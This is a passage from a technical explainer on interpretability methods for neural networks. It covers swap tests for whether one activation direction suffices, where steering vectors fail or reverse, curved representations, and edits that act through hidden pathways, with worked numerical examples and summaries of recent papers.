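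The task doesn't completely determine the number of dimensions either, because stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training) could reduce it and weaker regularisation could increase it. Most of the evidence also concerns how much the hidden states vary in each direction. For five-star ratings, two dimensions contained more than 98% of the variance, but a direction with little variance can still change the answer. In the earlier sentiment network, the two directions with the most variance did not include the sideways pushes from "not" and "extremely".

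### Replacing the rest of the activation

A more direct test is to hold s fixed, replace everything else in the activation, and see whether the winner changes. It works for any model in which one can edit activations:

1. Run the model on a base input and record its projection s and its winning output.
2. Run it on a donor input and save the activation h_d from the same layer and position.
3. Set the donor's projection to s and leave the rest of h_d unchanged.
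4. Put this activation into the base run, compute the remaining layers, and record the new winner.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs and report how often the winner changed.

If s is sufficient, replacing the rest of the activation never changes the winner. But the winner might also stay the same for other reasons, for instance if nearly all inputs have the same winner or if the model computes its answer from other token positions. For comparison, replacing the whole activation, including s, shows how often the winner can change at all.

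The activations A, B and C from the first example all give "no", so the test needs at least one more. Let G = (2, 4), whose logits are 6 for "yes" and 2 for "no". The four activations form 12 ordered pairs of base and donor:

| What the donor replaces | Changes with v along (0.6, 0.8) | Changes with v along (−1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except s | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Everything | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

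The first direction fails badly, since keeping its projection preserves the answer less often than keeping nothing. The second direction passes by construction because it is the difference between the readout rows. For the same reason, a perfect score at the last layer of a two-output model reveals nothing new, and the test is more informative at earlier layers.

The test resembles an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy part of the activation from one input, the donor, into the run of another and check whether the output follows the donor. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with 30 recurrent networks that had learned to tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. To make the output follow the donor more than 90% of the time, they had to copy two hidden units in ten networks, three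 in nineteen and four in one. No single unit was enough in any network, even though the task has only two answers. A test of individual neurons can therefore miss a scalar that is spread over several.

He and colleagues also derive how many swaps a claim requires. At an error level of 5%, the minimum average number is ln 20, or about 3, divided by the information each swap provides. If the winner never changes, showing that it changes less than 1% of the time takes about 300 random pairs. If the winner changes 5% of the time, showing that the rate is below 10% takes at least 180 pairs on average. The number of pairs required grows rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit.

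When the winner does change, it helps to plot the changes against s. If s is nearly sufficient, the changes should occur only in a narrow band around each boundary, where a small contribution from the rest of the activation can change the winner. Changes far from any boundary mean that something else in the activation also affects the decision.

A swap can also create a combination that no ordinary input produces, and the later layers may respond to it unusually. Choosing donors whose projection is already close to s reduces this problem because the edit is then small. The choice of donors can also change the test's result. In a sentiment network, the position along the line would probably seem sufficient if all the donor states came from neutral text. Donor states taken just after the word "not" would show that it isn't, provided the network then reads the same remaining words in both runs.

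## What does a map along a straight line miss?

A map along a straight line can be accurate for one prompt and one direction but still mislead about how the model produces its output in general. Another prompt may have its boundaries at different points, or its output may change in the opposite way when its activations are moved in the same direction. Moving along the line may also leave the region that real activations occupy, cut across a curve that the model's representation follows, or change the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. The output may also depend on activations that this movement doesn't change.

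### Other prompts have other boundaries

In the earlier example with four outputs, D = 1.5 + 0.5t is never the largest. Suppose a second prompt raises D's intercept to 1.9 and changes nothing else. D then overtakes B at t = 1.2 and stays ahead until C overtakes it at t = 1.8. The first prompt's map has a boundary between B and C at t = 1.5, but on the second prompt that point is in the middle of D's region.

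If only a linear readout follows the push, the push favours the same output of any pair on every prompt, but nonlinear layers remove that guarantee. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as whether the model accepts being corrected. For each question, they measured how fast the logit of the desired answer rose relative to that of the other answer as they steered more strongly. Every dataset contained some questions with a negative slope, where the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, and in several datasets these made up almost half of the questions.

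The answer format explains part of this. The researchers made A the desired answer to half of the questions and B to the other half. Suppose each unit of a vector's strength raises the desired answer by g, but also raises the letter A relative to B by c. The total effect is g + c on the questions where A is desired and g − c on the rest. If c is larger than g, exactly half of the questions move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found such biases, towards A in some datasets and B in others, even though they had balanced the letters in the data they used to compute the vector. In many datasets, however, most of the variation had some other cause.

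In later work on the same kind of data, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) added the full difference of means to the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets. This moved the output the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets, although the average effect was positive. Steering was more reliable where the individual pairs of activations differed in similar directions, and where the two groups of activations overlapped little along the vector. A researcher can check both before steering. The models are old and the questions are all multiple choice, so the rates may differ for current models writing free text.

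As with the birth years, an average over inputs can hide these reversals. For example, if the desired answer leads by −0.5 + t on two inputs and by 1 − t on a third, the first two switch to the desired answer at t = 0.5 and the third switches away from it at t = 1. All three give the desired answer only when t is between 0.5 and 1. The average lead is t/3, which suggests a boundary at t = 0, where none of the inputs has one, and a benefit from increasing t as far as possible.

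Partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one input variable, have the same problem. Statisticians usually address it by drawing a separate curve for each case, which works equally well here. The individual curves show the spread of the boundaries, the share of inputs that have none and the share that switch in the wrong direction. With 500 inputs, a share of one third has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the sample doesn't need to be enormous.

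*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classifies the prompts on which steering failed to produce the target token. In the most common type, which made up 30 to 90% of failures depending on the experiment, the prompt's activation had a negative projection onto the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model doesn't represent the concept for those prompts. A simpler possibility is that these activations start further from the boundary and need a stronger push. A map for each prompt would show whether they do. In another 10 to 27% of failures, the output was highly sensitive to small disturbances, and steering at those points had almost no effect.

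*IDEEA* (2026) proposes choosing the direction for each input by matching its activation to a cluster, instead of using one direction for all inputs. This may well steer better, but maps of inputs in different clusters then have different axes, so their boundaries can't be compared.

### Boundaries that no input reaches

Moving an activation along a straight line can take it to a point that no real input would produce. The model still produces an output there, so the map can contain a boundary that does not affect the model's behaviour on real inputs.

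The obvious check is to compare the boundary with the projections of natural activations from the same layer and token position. In the first example, the activations (3, 1), (4.2, 2.6) and (6, 3) have projections from 2.6 to 6.0. The boundary for (3, 1) is inside this range, at 5.1, but the boundary for (6, 3) is well outside it, at 8.5.

But the projection is only one coordinate. Along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), the three activations have the values −1.8, −1.8 and −3.0. Only the activation at −3.0 has a projection above 5.1. The other two have projections of at most 4.6, so the boundary at 5.1 lies beyond any projection observed for activations with a perpendicular value of −1.8.

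Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that unnatural combinations are almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disk of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disk. Setting a projection to another input's value mixes coordinates in the same way. The only shape that never causes this problem is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also examined three common kinds of edit in real models, including shifts along a difference of means. In all three, the edited activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

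Correlations between coordinates can be used to measure how unnatural a point is. Suppose two coordinates each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Pushing the first to 2 while the second stays at 0 produces an unusual combination, because natural activations with a first coordinate of 2 have a second coordinate of about 1.6, give or take 0.6. The point's Mahalanobis distance from the average, which takes the correlation into account, is 2/√(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 3.3. If the activations are Gaussian, only about 0.4% are at least that far out, while about 5% have a first coordinate at least 2 away from its average.

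In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance requires reliable estimates of millions of correlations. A less demanding alternative is to find the natural activation closest to the moved one and compare the distance between them with the usual distance between natural neighbours. Reporting either measure beside the map shows readers which boundaries lie near natural activations.

Grant and colleagues regard a large distance as harmless when the later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation, since that part then has no effect on the output. They also stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A boundary that no natural input reaches can still be used to make a model answer "yes", as long as the resulting text is good enough, but it can't explain why the model normally says "yes". Boundaries at very large strengths are the least informative, because the limiting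 output there no longer depends on the prompt.

### When the representation is curved

A straight line between two natural activations can pass outside the natural region. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case where the correct intermediate values are known. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers kept the standard deviation at 100, varied the mean from 300 to 700, and found that the activations lay along a curve.

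Moving the model's activation halfway along the straight line from the average for a mean of 300 to the average for 700 gave roughly the intended mean of 500, but made the distribution much too wide. A curved path through the average activations for the intermediate means kept the width much closer to 100. Moving along a single axis labelled "mean" therefore also changed the model's uncertainty.

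The curve alone doesn't explain the widening, because for a perfect normal distribution the straight line should have worked. Apart from a constant that softmax cancels, the number x has the logit

xμ/σ² − x²/(2σ²)

where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. This is linear in μ. Since the researchers edited the last layer's activations, the undivided logits halfway between 300 and 700 would be exactly those for 500, with the same width. The slopes and intercepts would lie on a downward-opening parabola, so every number from 300 to 700 would win in turn. Final normalisation is an unlikely culprit too, because the activation is shorter at the midpoint and dividing by a smaller length makes the distribution narrower.

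A more plausible cause is that the model's probabilities for unlikely numbers are too high. Suppose no logit falls more than 4 below the peak. Halfway along the line, the logits for 300, 500 and 700 are then equal, which makes the distribution very wide. The most likely number jumps from 300 to 700 at that point, and 500 is never the single most likely number. A map of this line would have one sharp boundary, although the model can represent every mean between 300 and 700.

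In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked well on nearby pairs of means but gradually failed on more distant ones. Researchers can run the same check on other directions. If a direction fitted on one part of a range fails on another, a single straight axis describes the whole range poorly. The experiment covers only numerical lists, where "halfway" is unusually easy to define. For a trait such as honesty, there is no agreed set of intermediate prompts to compare the midpoint with.

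Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied curved paths to four traits, including power-seeking. For each trait, they first learned a curved surface from the activations and compared the shortest path between two activations within the surface with the straight-line distance. The ratio of these lengths is 1 on a flat surface, 1.11 along a quarter circle and 1.57 along a half circle. They found many pairs of activations with ratios well above 1 and took this as evidence against a flat geometry.

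That inference is weak because the method measures the path in the units of the activation space, but the straight line in the compressed coordinates of the network that learned the surface. If that network stored a perfectly flat sheet at half its real size, the ratio would be 2 everywhere. If it scaled the sheet unequally in different directions, the ratio would vary between pairs, again without any curvature.

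Raval and colleagues compare straight steering with a curved alternative. They map the activation into a space whose coordinates include squares or cubes of the original ones, take a straight step there, and convert the result back, which gives a curved step in the original space. They then add back the part of the activation that the mapping can't reproduce. On artificial data lying on a strongly curved sphere, this left the points about three times closer to the data than a straight push did. They also report consistent gains over straight steering in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini. Both models are small, however, and the curved method has more adjustable parts, which give it more chances to fit the test.

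Some representations do not lie along a single axis, even approximately, such as the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues (2024) found in language models. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle and the model outputs the day with the closest angle. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through the regions of Tuesday and Wednesday, so the map looks orderly. But halfway along the line, the activation is only 22% as far from the centre as at the ends, and all the logits shrink in proportion. The line also covers only half of the possible angles, so however far it is extended in either direction, it never reaches Friday, Saturday or Sunday, whereas moving around the circle reaches all seven days.

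A more general proposal is to describe the activation space by regions, each with its own directions, instead of by directions that apply everywhere. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions. They describe an activation by its region and its offset from that region's centre. Some regions contain a single word in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as films. A concept such as emotion usually extends over several neighbouring regions.

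Shafran and colleagues steer by moving an activation a chosen fraction of the way towards a region's centre. This outperformed steering with sparse-autoencoder features in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and fit to the concept. Each path is still straight, but its direction depends on where the activation starts. All the paths end at the centre, where nothing of the original activation is left. A map along such a path therefore shows how much of the prompt's information must be removed before the output changes, rather than how far to push along a fixed direction.

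### Directions that work through the wrong pathway

A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use, as with the carries in arithmetic. Pushing along such a direction has no specific effect. A push can also change the output through a part of the network that natural inputs never activate, which is harder to notice.

Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that swapping projections between inputs can do this. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for texts about men and −1 for texts about women, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 for every natural input, but later layers would switch from "she" to "he" if it rose above 0.5. Swapping either coordinate between two texts doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 in both texts.

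The diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) perfectly separates texts about men, whose projection is 0.71, from texts about women, whose projection is −0.71. Setting the projection of a text about a woman to 0.71 moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output becomes "he". The direction seems both to represent gender and to control the pronoun, although neither of its components does both. The new projection and the perpendicular coordinate are each within their natural ranges, but their combination is new.

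Grant and colleagues give an example with an ordinary difference of means. Their small network has three ReLU units and chooses class A if any of them is above zero, and class B otherwise. The researchers start from a natural activation of class B and add t times the difference of means. Before ReLU, the three units then have these values:

- first unit: 0.25t − 0.5
- second unit: 0.5t − 0.5
- third unit: 1.5t − 1

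The third unit turns on first, at t = 2/3, so the map has a boundary there. But this unit is off for every natural activation of either class. Disabling it moves the boundary to t = 1, where the second unit turns on. The second unit is also on for some natural activations of class A.

To check for a hidden pathway, the researchers suggest projecting the moved activation back onto the natural activations of class A, or mixtures of them. At t = 1, this turns the third unit off and undoes the switch to class A. But the projected point is exactly the average of the two natural class A activations, and the network assigns that average to class B. A failed check may therefore reflect a gap in the middle of class A instead of a hidden pathway.

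Hidden pathways can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, a third class, C, depends on a number that comes from elsewhere in the input. The network outputs C when this number is above 1.25 for the unmodified activation, but above 0.75 after the push. Tests in contexts where the number is below 0.75 would show no side effect.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied to Makelov and colleagues by disputing how often such cases occur in practice. This is hard to settle by observation because nobody knows for certain which pathways a large model uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit had a threshold just above the highest value any test prompt produced, so it stayed off in normal use. The researchers could switch the pathways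 off, so they knew exactly which edits depended on them.

Their results support Makelov and colleagues' warning about directions found by distributed alignment search. This method uses gradient descent to train a direction so that swapping the projection onto it makes the output follow the donor. Because the search accepts whatever changes the output in this way, it will find a shortcut if one exists. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of the successful swaps along such directions worked mainly through planted pathways of the three more conspicuous types. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

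Measuring the distance from natural activations at the edited layer didn't help identify misleading edits. The researchers scored each successful edit by its distance from its natural neighbours and measured how often an edit that used a planted pathway scored higher than a genuine one. On the pronoun task, this happened between 21% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the misleading edits were usually closer to natural activations. A plausible reason is that a smaller edit can change the answer through a planted pathway than through the model's own mechanism. The distance checks described above can identify a boundary that is far from natural activations, but a small distance doesn't show that the boundary is genuine.

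A test further along the network worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edit while keeping every later neuron they monitored within its range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This measure ranked misleading edits above genuine ones 82–100% of the time when individual neurons had left their normal range. Hidden pathways in which every neuron stays within its range remain an open problem. When the researchers spread a pathway over 128 such neurons, the figure fell to 39–70% in the three larger models.

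In models without planted pathways, the results favour Wu and colleagues. At most 0.2% of the successful pushes along a difference of means depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range, even though the pushes were up to five times the full difference. In Pythia 6.9B, the researchers also trained directions that had to avoid the most obvious signal. None of the 2,232 successful swaps in the least restricted version of this test showed this dependence. The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, where about 30% of the successful swaps along such restricted directions showed it on a grammar task. However, the criterion behind these numbers can miss most cases in which every neuron stays within its range. In models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of them.

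In a line map, a direction computed as a difference of means is less likely to activate a hidden pathway than one optimised to change the output, because nothing in its calculation rewards a shortcut. With either kind of direction, one can redraw the map with the later neurons held to their normal ranges and see whether the boundary moves.

### Decisions made elsewhere in the network

Many experiments edit the activation of only one token, but the same information may be present at several. Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 4, with two tokens contributing 2 each, and one unit of steering at either token reduces the lead by 1. Steering one token puts the boundary at t = 4, while steering both puts it at t = 2. If only one token is steered and its contribution levels off at 1 in favour of "yes", "no" still leads by 1 and the map has no boundary. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token, whereas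 Taimeskhanov and colleagues usually steered every token of the prompt, so their steering strengths wouldn't be comparable even with the same vector.

Information can also bypass the edited layer. If a researcher changes only what one layer adds to the residual stream, the stream still carries everything earlier layers wrote. Changing the stream itself prevents this for the edited token. But an earlier layer may already have copied the information to other tokens, and later attention layers can read it from there.

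The location of gender information varies between models. In Liu and Chen's experiments, edits at the subject of the sentence, such as "king", rarely changed the pronoun in Qwen2.5 7B. The standard edits produced 1,053 successful pronoun changes in total in that model, compared with 6,732 in Pythia 6.9B over the same number of experiments. A flat map at the subject token of Qwen2.5 7B would therefore be weak evidence about whether the direction represents gender.

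The most useful comparison is to replace the whole activation at the same layer and token, as in the test for a sufficient scalar. If the output stays the same, the decision doesn't depend on the activation there, so a flat map can't be used to judge any direction. If replacing the whole activation changes the output but pushing along v doesn't, the cause is the direction or the range of strengths.

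Later layers can also counteract a push. This self-repair led Heinzerling and Inui to edit five layers at once. In the example with "yes" and "no", "no" leads by 1.5 at the base point and each unit of t reduces the lead by 0.6, so the boundary is at t = 2.5. If a later layer responds to the push by restoring 0.4 of that 0.6, each unit reduces the lead by only 0.2, and the boundary moves to t = 7.5. If the layer restored the full 0.6, the map would be flat, even though the model's readout would respond to the direction as strongly as before.

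Researchers can measure this compensation by recording what the later layers add in the unmodified run and holding those contributions fixed while pushing. In the example, the boundary then returns to 2.5, and the difference between the two maps is the size of the compensation. The frozen map has its own weakness, because it combines a moved activation with responses to the original one, which never happens in normal use. Compensation also complicates the test for hidden pathways. Liu and Chen point out that when they hold neurons to their normal ranges, other components may react to the restriction, so the test can overstate how much the decision depended on the unusual activity.
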